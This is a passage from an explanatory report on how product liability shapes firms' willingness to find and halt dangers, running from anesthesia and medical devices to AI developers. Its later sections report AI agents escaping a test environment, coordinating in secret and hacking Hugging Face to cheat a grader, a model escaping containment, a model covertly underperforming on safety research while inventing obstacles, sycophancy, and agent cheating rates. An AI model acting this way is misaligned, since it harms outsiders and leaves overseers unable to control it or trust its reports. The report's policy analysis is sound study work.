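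In many of the worst injuries, the patient had stopped getting enough oxygen, sometimes because the breathing tube had gone down the wrong passage, and nobody had noticed in time. In a 1989 analysis, reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented about a third of the injuries in the files. Two devices that cost little compared with a brain injury would have prevented nearly all of those. One clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and the other measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

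The society adopted its first monitoring standards in October 1986 and later added both devices to them. It had as a model the standards that Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted in 1985 after reviewing claims against their doctors. The national project published its main findings too late to inspire the society's first standards, but those findings strengthened the case for the devices.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, credit the project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths. The size of the fall is disputed. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, estimated that the death rate had fallen by a factor of about fifty, from two deaths per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. The anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse argued in 2002 that this improvement was largely a myth. In the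 hospitals he studied, anesthesia contributed to about one death per 13,000 anesthetics, not much better than some older estimates.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The lowest figures come from studies that counted only deaths caused entirely by anesthesia, often in fairly healthy patients, while Lagasse also counted very sick patients for whom anesthesia was one cause among several. It is also uncertain whether the monitors caused the improvement. In the pooled claims, the share involving death or brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000, with no obvious change in the trend when the monitors were introduced. A trial of more than 20,000 patients, published in 1993, found that the finger device helped staff notice low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications. The trial was too small to show whether the device prevented very rare deaths.

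The project is therefore stronger evidence that liability can make people look for danger than it is for any estimate of how many lives this saved. People often avoid looking because what they find could lead to new claims, but these victims had already sued, so studying their cases could not bring new claims over the same injuries. Premiums also rose for the whole specialty, so careful doctors had a reason to want careless ones to improve.

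Individual hospitals have learned from lawsuits too. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), by the UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz, reports a survey of more than 400 people who handled claims, risk and patient safety in hospitals. Many said that their hospitals used lawsuits to find mistakes that staff had not reported, and that the case files often gave a fuller account than internal records. They were describing their own work, so they may have exaggerated how much their hospitals learned. Most of the police departments Schwartz had studied earlier made little effort to learn from the lawsuits against them. Cities often pay police settlements out of general funds, so a department may have little to gain from preventing future lawsuits.

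### Where AI developers fit

| Case | Who held the evidence | Did anyone pool it early? | Was there a cheap fix? | Could the product be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | The companies | No | No | No |
| PFOA | DuPont and 3M | No | Yes, an incinerator | Mostly |
| Social media | The platforms | No | For some features | Disputed |
| Cyberattacks | The attacked companies and their lawyers | Rarely | Often | Partly |
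| Anesthesia | Insurers and hospitals | Yes | Yes, monitors | Mostly |

A cheap fix is not enough, because DuPont had one available for about $1 million a year. Anesthesia differed mainly in who knew about the harm. Patients' families usually knew when something had gone wrong in the operating room, and outsiders could study the insurers' files. Because the list has only one clear success, nobody can say which condition mattered most.

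AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including test results, training records and many of the logs. Companies that deploy the models hold records of their own incidents. Outsiders can test a released model and may embarrass its developer by finding problems it chose not to look for. They can't test a model that a developer uses only in-house, which makes that situation closer to the PFOA case.

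Nobody has yet pooled AI claims on the scale of the anesthesia project. Trout and colleagues list a shared incident database among the things insurers still need to build. They also report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. This concentration should make patterns easier to find, because one developer may see thousands of similar failures, but it also makes anonymity harder to preserve. Leaving names off a form protects an anesthesiologist because there are thousands of them, but a competitor could often guess which of three developers a report was about.

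Closed claims would also accumulate slowly, because claims often take years to resolve. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer closed a file on a bookkeeping agent, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Some lessons would still be useful, such as which accounts the agent could open without approval, but others would apply only to a model that no one used anymore.

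Some misbehavior has a cheap fix. If an agent deletes files by mistake, its deployer can keep backups and require approval for deletions. But nobody knows how to reliably correct a system that hides its aims, so a bad test result may leave the developer to choose between withdrawing the model and selling something it knows to be dangerous. Developers therefore have the most to lose from testing for this kind of misbehavior.

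Still, AI developers have a commercial reason to study misbehavior, because customers want agents that do what they are told, so they are unlikely to shut this research down altogether, as Philip Morris did with DeNoble's laboratory. They could more easily do what companies do after cyberattacks, which is to keep investigating but write less down and show it to fewer people. The pressure they already face to say less in public, though limited, makes this more likely. An engineer might then fix the immediate fault, but the people who decide on releases and those at other companies would not learn how serious it had been.

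## What happens when liability is raised or lowered

Many of the failures at firms such as Bayer, GM and DuPont became public because somebody sued. A firm that quietly drops a product after a bad test leaves no victims and no court file. Famous cases therefore make firms look worse than they are, but nobody can tell from the cases how much worse.

Suppose 100 firms each get a bad test result. Eighty drop the product and 20 hide the result, and lawsuits later expose ten of the cover-ups. The public then knows of those ten cover-ups and no withdrawals, even though most of the firms dropped the product, as optimists about liability expect.

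Higher liability can make firms look worse while they improve. Suppose it persuades five of the 20 firms to drop their products, but also attracts more lawyers, who expose 80 percent of the remaining 15 cover-ups. The public then hears of 12 cover-ups instead of ten.

Cases like the famous ones are rare in the medical device industry. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 large device makers from 1995 to 2020. In a typical year, a firm recalled products over a risk to patients in about 4 percent of its product categories and faced mass federal lawsuits in only about 0.4 percent.

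Lawsuits also tend to follow evidence that is already public. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device report many injuries and malfunctions in bulk, and kept these 5.8 million reports out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that devices with more public reports were more likely to attract lawsuits, while hidden reports made no difference. The famous cases therefore probably leave out some of the best-hidden dangers and the firms that stopped early.

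A fairer test compares firms under different laws, or the same firms before and after a change in liability.

### Accidents when liability rose

American product liability expanded greatly in the 1970s and 1980s, as courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and many more people sued. If liability prevents accidents, accident rates should have fallen faster than before.

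Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, found no sign that product liability has made widely sold products safer. They argue that this is because customers and regulators already press the makers of these products to make them safe. For example, buyers wanted electronic stability control, which prevents skids, so carmakers fitted it to many cars before regulators required it. Liability can help with precautions that buyers and regulators both overlook, such as a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, although courts may overlook them too.

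Their main evidence comes from other researchers' studies of three products.

| Product | How liability grew | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Crash-safety lawsuits increased between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
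| DPT vaccine (diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) | Lawsuits rose from about two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

None of these studies rules out a modest benefit. Accident rates often fall more slowly once makers have found the easy improvements, so the aircraft trend might have flattened anyway. The car study measured liability by counting reported court cases, a crude guide to what carmakers expected to pay.

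A wider study by the law professor George Priest also found no visible effect on accidents, but it included many accidents that had nothing to do with products. If defective products caused 5 percent of all accidents and liability prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 1 percent, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide.

John Graham, who carried out the car study, also examined five safety problems in detail, including the Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement, because other pressures would eventually have produced it, but that in some cases liability seemed to speed it up. Speed matters a great deal when a firm already has a warning. For example, people died while GM delayed its recall of the Cobalt.

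### The dispute over the evidence

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that these studies measure only what stricter liability added to existing legal claims, not how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Victims could already sue for negligence, fraud or breach of warranty before product liability expanded.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell reply that they never proposed abolishing all product liability. They also argue that if negligence claims had made firms careful, broader liability should have made them even more careful and reduced accidents.

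Moving from negligence to strict liability may not change a firm's precautions, even when removing liability would. Suppose a $10 guard on a machine prevents $30 of expected harm. Under negligence law, a firm that leaves off the guard must pay for the harm, so it fits the guard. Under strict liability, it also fits the guard, because spending $10 is better than paying $30. If nobody could sue, the firm could save $10 by leaving off the guard, unless customers or regulators noticed.

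Polinsky and Shavell's argument is stronger on the size of the increase. Aircraft makers' liability costs rose about ninefold, and lawsuits over the DPT vaccine rose about a hundredfold, so firms faced much higher expected costs whichever legal standard the courts applied. If firms had been neglecting cheap precautions because few victims sued, one would expect safety to improve somewhat.

Goldberg and Zipursky also think aircraft and vaccines are poor guides to ordinary products, because much of what keeps a plane in the air also prevents its most serious accident, and biology limits how a vaccine maker can change its product. Polinsky and Shavell answer that aircraft makers can still add backup parts or make a plane harder to stall. But they accept that customers and regulators may put more pressure on these industries than on the average maker of a widely sold product.

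Customers can be slow to notice danger. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Geistfeld (1997) explains in *Products Liability* why users learn so little from experience. If a product's risk of injury doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, almost every user will still have no accident and no reason to suspect anything.

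Lawsuits can also strengthen the other pressures on firms, because they produce news stories and alert regulators. Customers and regulators might therefore do less to keep products safe if victims could no longer sue. Polinsky and Shavell reply that the accident studies should have picked up this indirect benefit too. The studies should have detected a large benefit, but they could easily have missed a small one.

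Each side says the other has too little evidence. Goldberg and Zipursky think a few rough studies are no basis for giving up a body of law. They cite 1983 interviews in which executives at large firms said that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear direction. Polinsky and Shavell distrust such surveys and point out that their critics cite no study finding that product liability reduced accidents. They also stress the system's cost, comparing it to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

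Polinsky and Shavell have the better evidence on accidents, which shows that a large increase in liability did not produce a large, visible improvement in safety in three closely regulated industries. But their argument applies less well to AI agents, whose makers face much less pressure from regulators. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms strangers, because strangers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. An agent that hacks a booking system or empties someone else's bank account harms strangers in this way.

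### Accidents when liability fell

In 1994 Congress largely ended the liability of small-aircraft makers for planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes before and after they passed this age limit, and found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker was exempt. Pilots and owners also seemed to behave more cautiously, apparently because they could no longer count on compensation from the maker.

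This is fairly good evidence that liability affects users as well as makers. But the makers had designed and sold these planes many years earlier, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability leads to safer designs or earlier withdrawals. Something similar might happen with AI agents, since a business that can't recover its losses from the developer has more reason to check what its agent does.

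Liability can also keep old products in use. Randy Nelson and James Drews found in 2008 that strict liability had increased the accident rate of small aircraft by reducing sales of new ones. People kept flying older, more dangerous planes. Similarly, if fear of lawsuits delayed a safer AI model, customers would keep using the old one.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding those in motor vehicles, in American states that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 and states that did not. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports their estimate that the reforms prevented 24,000 deaths over the two decades, or about 1,200 a year. Rubin and Shepherd argue that liability raises the prices of goods and services that make people safer, so people use less of them.

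The explanation is plausible for things like safety devices or emergency medical care. The estimate is harder to trust, because states that limit lawsuits may differ from other states in ways that also affect accidents. In addition, many accidental deaths involve no product that a maker could have improved. Even if the estimate is right, it combines the effects of several reforms and doesn't show how firms responded to warnings about their own products.

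### The device makers that gained immunity

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court gave some medical device makers much more protection from lawsuits than others. The FDA puts the riskiest new devices, such as pacemakers, through a full safety review. It clears many others after a lighter check that they are similar to a device already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that makers of fully reviewed devices became immune from many claims under state law, including strict liability and negligence claims that would add to the federal requirements. Makers of the other devices remained exposed to such claims.

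Galasso and Luo found that the ruling made lawsuits over fully reviewed devices less common relative to lawsuits over risky devices that had received only the lighter check. Some plaintiffs still got around the ruling, for example by blaming a manufacturing fault instead of the design.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals then increased more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. This suggests that fear of damages had been holding back some risky devices, as the optimists would predict. But the increase in approvals doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off, because a high-risk device, such as a new heart implant, can save far more patients than it harms.

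### When liability stops firms from selling

Moderate liability seems to encourage research, while very high liability seems to discourage it. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs generally spent more on research and introduced more new products. The relationship reversed when liability costs were very high relative to sales. Firms can reduce moderate costs by designing safer products, but may do better to leave the market when costs are very high.

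The study compares different firms at about the same time, so it can't establish whether liability costs affect innovation or the other way around. Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change also have higher liability costs, which could mean that inventive firms attract more lawsuits. A later study by Galasso and Luo partly addresses this problem. It found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, inventors there filed fewer patents for medical devices. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits may have been less interested in buying safer equipment.

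The clearest example of firms stopping sales because of liability is in medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of an artificial jaw joint, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and could afford to pay. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants threatened other suppliers at about the same time. In response, large suppliers stopped selling their materials for use in implants, even for products with no known connection to these failures.

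In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because inventors might have abandoned those anyway. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other devices.

Galasso and Luo found that American firms' implant patents fell even compared with those of foreign firms, which faced similar demand but had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the fall was not due to lower demand alone, though patients had heard frightening stories about implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

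Like Merrell Dow with Bendectin, the suppliers had little to lose by stopping. Implants brought in only a small part of their revenue, and a single lawsuit could cost far more than they earned from those sales. DuPont had far more to lose by giving up PFOA.

Liability can therefore make a firm stop, but the implant suppliers were reacting to the risk of lawsuits, not to bad test results for each product. Heart valves and artificial joints also lost their suppliers. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any harm the devices might have done.

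An AI developer could drop whole groups of customers in the same way. If hospitals or small robotics firms brought in little revenue and led to expensive claims, the developer could refuse to serve them, even if its model worked well for them.

### What firms do while people are suing them

When people sue over a medical device, its maker usually stays in that market but introduces fewer new products. Galasso and Luo studied 45 device makers, 16 of which faced mass federal lawsuits. In a year without litigation, a firm had about a 37 percent chance of applying to sell a new device in the affected product categories. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Competitors' applications in the same categories also fell, by about half as much.

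The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Whether they were short or long, applications stayed low until they ended and then recovered, so difficult engineering doesn't seem to explain the whole delay. Galasso and Luo suggest that firms were partly worried that victims' lawyers could present a redesign as a sign that the original was defective. Ben-Shahar makes a similar argument about recalls, where the firm delays a withdrawal instead of a replacement.

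During the lawsuits, firms were more likely to patent safety-related inventions, but this effect faded afterward. A smaller share of the reports about devices they introduced during or after litigation involved injury or death. These devices may have been safer, but Galasso and Luo couldn't calculate an injury rate because they didn't know how many patients used them. Doctors might also have avoided using devices from a troubled category on their sickest patients.

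Galasso and Luo found no sign that litigation made firms more likely to leave a product category for good. However, they counted a firm as having left only if it went five years without applying to sell anything new in the category. A company that stopped selling one faulty hip implant but kept developing others would not count. The study therefore doesn't show whether firms withdrew the devices that had led to the lawsuits.

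### The decision to stop

Most of these studies track accidents, prices, patents or new products, and few measure whether firms halt after a warning. The studies of car recalls come closer, but they don't separate the effect of liability from that of other pressures on carmakers. A firm can also make safer products in general and still respond badly when one goes wrong.

A researcher could use *Riegel* to test more directly how liability affects the decision to recall a product. The test would measure the time from the first injury reports to a recall, before and after 2008, for devices that gained immunity and for similar devices that did not. If liability makes firms stop sooner, recalls of the immune devices should have become slower relative to the others. If Ben-Shahar is right that firms delay recalls to avoid alerting past victims, recalls of the immune devices should have become relatively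 faster, because a recall would bring fewer successful lawsuits.

Such a comparison would still leave out products that firms abandoned before selling them. To count those, researchers would need firms' internal test results.

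## What AI developers did when their models misbehaved

AI developers have published some of the internal results that researchers would need for such a test. Most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI, so the evidence is mainly about one company. The useful facts about each episode are what staff saw, who heard about it, what the company halted, and whether any document gives liability as a reason.

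Public documents can't settle whether fear of liability influenced how a company responded to misbehavior. A company that said it had stopped a model for fear of lawsuits would be telling future plaintiffs that it had expected the model to hurt people. A company's silence about liability is therefore only weak evidence that liability played no part.

### A flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this had happened. The model had done well on the company's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the trial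 users liked it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The people in charge had overruled the testers' doubts, but they reversed the decision within days once the public could see the problem. The reversal cost OpenAI very little because the old version was ready and customers could keep using ChatGPT.

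OpenAI's account doesn't mention liability. At the time, Character.AI already faced a lawsuit blaming its chatbot for a death, but the first such lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed by Adam Raine's family, came four months later.

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Later that month, the Raines sued over their son's conversations with the model, and other families followed. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only about 0.1 percent of users chose the model on a given day. Judging by these dates, falling demand explains the withdrawal better than the lawsuits do.

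### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious episode involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. In July 2026, the company was testing how well this model and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Agents running on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI agent acts outside its operator's limits without being told to.

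About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

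The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. A few recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

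OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on July 7.
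- From July 11 to July 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to stop the test. The next day they connected it to the break-in.

The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had linked the board to the test eight days earlier. As in the GM ignition switch case, the people making the decisions lacked information that other employees had. Higher damages would probably not have changed the advice on June 27, because the on-call team apparently didn't think the test was dangerous.

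The prospect of damages might have changed how OpenAI prepared. The company already used software to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the current version, which it has improved with hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A test that used $1 million of computing would therefore need about $200,000 of monitoring. In a negligence case, the plaintiff would ask why OpenAI had not used monitoring software it already had.

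By July 23 OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with that family of research models and locked away the files needed to run them. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It did not take any product off the market, including GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI defends this by saying that the customer version has safeguards that were switched off for the test. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

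The harm came from testing before any release, so keeping the research model off the market would not have prevented it. Product liability would probably not apply. Hugging Face could claim negligence, but it might have to persuade a court that its losses were property damage and not purely financial. Regulators could also have difficulty, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

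OpenAI does not cite liability as a reason for the shutdowns in any of its accounts. But lawyers took part in the response, and outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked for OpenAI's outside counsel. This arrangement often keeps findings secret after cyberattacks, but OpenAI published a 37-page report.

OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. In Ben-Shahar's model, a company loses little by admitting something its victim already knows or is about to discover. No victim had reported the activity in late May, and the public did not learn about it until August.

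### What the outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

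OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report points out every removal that was important to METR's conclusions. But the scope excluded the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The public account of who knew what in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements.

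METR also admits that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Two pauses and a delayed release

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

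OpenAI gave both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, according to an August report by Fortune (2026). The report also describes the pause as OpenAI's first over safety. The company said the extra security work had caused great cost and delay to its research, but did not mention liability.

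Liability may still have given the company a reason to follow its safety policy. A company that publishes a policy and then breaks it can face a claim that it deceived the public, and California is now making such a claim against OpenAI. A published promise to stop can make continuing more expensive even before anyone is hurt. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the next promise vaguer.

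OpenAI also now gives staff 30 minutes after a serious alert to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Under this rule, the on-call team on June 27 would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The article says of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

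The August pause delayed Astra but did not keep it off the market. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan.

On September 20 another research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that a kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

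The optimists' best evidence from OpenAI came on September 28, when the company delayed an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in testing and researchers raised security concerns. No regulator had ordered the delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

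But OpenAI was under outside pressure. In August, 15 state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and pause the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the research model as released.) AI executives were also due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after OpenAI announced the delay.

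The delay was also fairly cheap, because OpenAI could keep selling the existing Astra. If the update would have added $50 million a month in profit and took six weeks to fix, OpenAI gave up $75 million. If the existing Astra earned $1 billion a month, withdrawing it for the same six weeks would have cost $1.5 billion. By mid-November OpenAI was selling a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had either fixed the model or replaced it. Optimists can reasonably count this as a success if the newer version behaves better.

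### Poor work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had done worse work on some safety research and had not disclosed this. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with matched coding tasks, in which Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

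Astra did worse on tasks it had ethical doubts about. OpenAI thinks Astra would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The performance gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company could not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, so they may be less dependable than the company's estimate about the July break-in suggests.

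OpenAI told the public about the problem and kept selling Astra models. Liability gives it little reason to stop selling them, because the main victim was OpenAI. An outside laboratory that bought Astra for safety research might also get poor work, but it would struggle to prove that the work was poor when OpenAI's own monitors mostly couldn't detect it. The greater danger is indirect, because a developer whose model does poor work on the tests for its successor may underestimate the chance that the successor will do serious harm.

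### Staff who doubt the next models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was based on more than two dozen sources. The models were far more powerful than those the companies were selling, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

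OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back models, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article doesn't show how many employees have these doubts or whether the people who decide on releases share them. It gives no sign that liability prompted the debate.

Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would remove the risk of lawsuits from customers, but not the risk to outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A developer could still profit from a dangerous model it didn't sell by using it for research, so a decision not to release a model is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. If such a model later hurt someone, the employees' warnings would help the victim's lawyers argue for punitive damages.

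### Cheating by models on sale

Companies routinely sell models they know sometimes misbehave. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. It used 25 scenarios, and the results varied widely.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
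| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's result fits the idea that holding back GPT-6.1 Astra helped, but nobody can tell from the table because it has no score for that version. Differences in liability can't explain why one of Google's two models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, since the company has the same assets and faces the same courts for both. The developers had little time to react to the tracker, but they test their own models and would have known that some of them cheated.

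Most cheating probably causes too little financial loss to create much liability. Suppose customers give an agent a million tasks a month and it cheats on half of them. If one cheat in a thousand causes a $500 loss, customers lose $250,000 a month. If they trace and recover a tenth of that, the developer pays $25,000. Under the same assumptions, an agent that cheated on 0.8 percent of tasks would cost its developer $400 a month. The difference of $24,600 a month would hardly pay for one engineer, let alone justify withdrawing a popular product.

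Even $25,000 may be too high, because most of these losses would be purely financial, and negligence law rarely covers such losses. Contracts also often limit what the seller owes. Customers who can measure cheating may buy a different model, so a public ranking could put more pressure on developers than lawsuits would.

Cheating can still be an early sign of much more damaging behavior. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A developer that considered only the damage cheating usually does would have underestimated the danger.

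### Two lawsuits about chatbots

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. When announcing the suit, the Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

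Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If courts agreed, the person who decides on releases would risk his own money as well as the company's.

Eight other states sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

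### Two lawsuits about loss of control

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups want to block the companies from developing AI models. They are asking only for court orders, not compensation.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which the four groups filed together, alleges incidents at different developers, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, an attempt to hack a university library, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. It also alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

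California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

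California argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate. In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests.

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with misbehavior since the break-in. OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. It also said it had created a framework for finding and disclosing further incidents.

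OpenAI said the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information and support practical safety standards for the whole industry.

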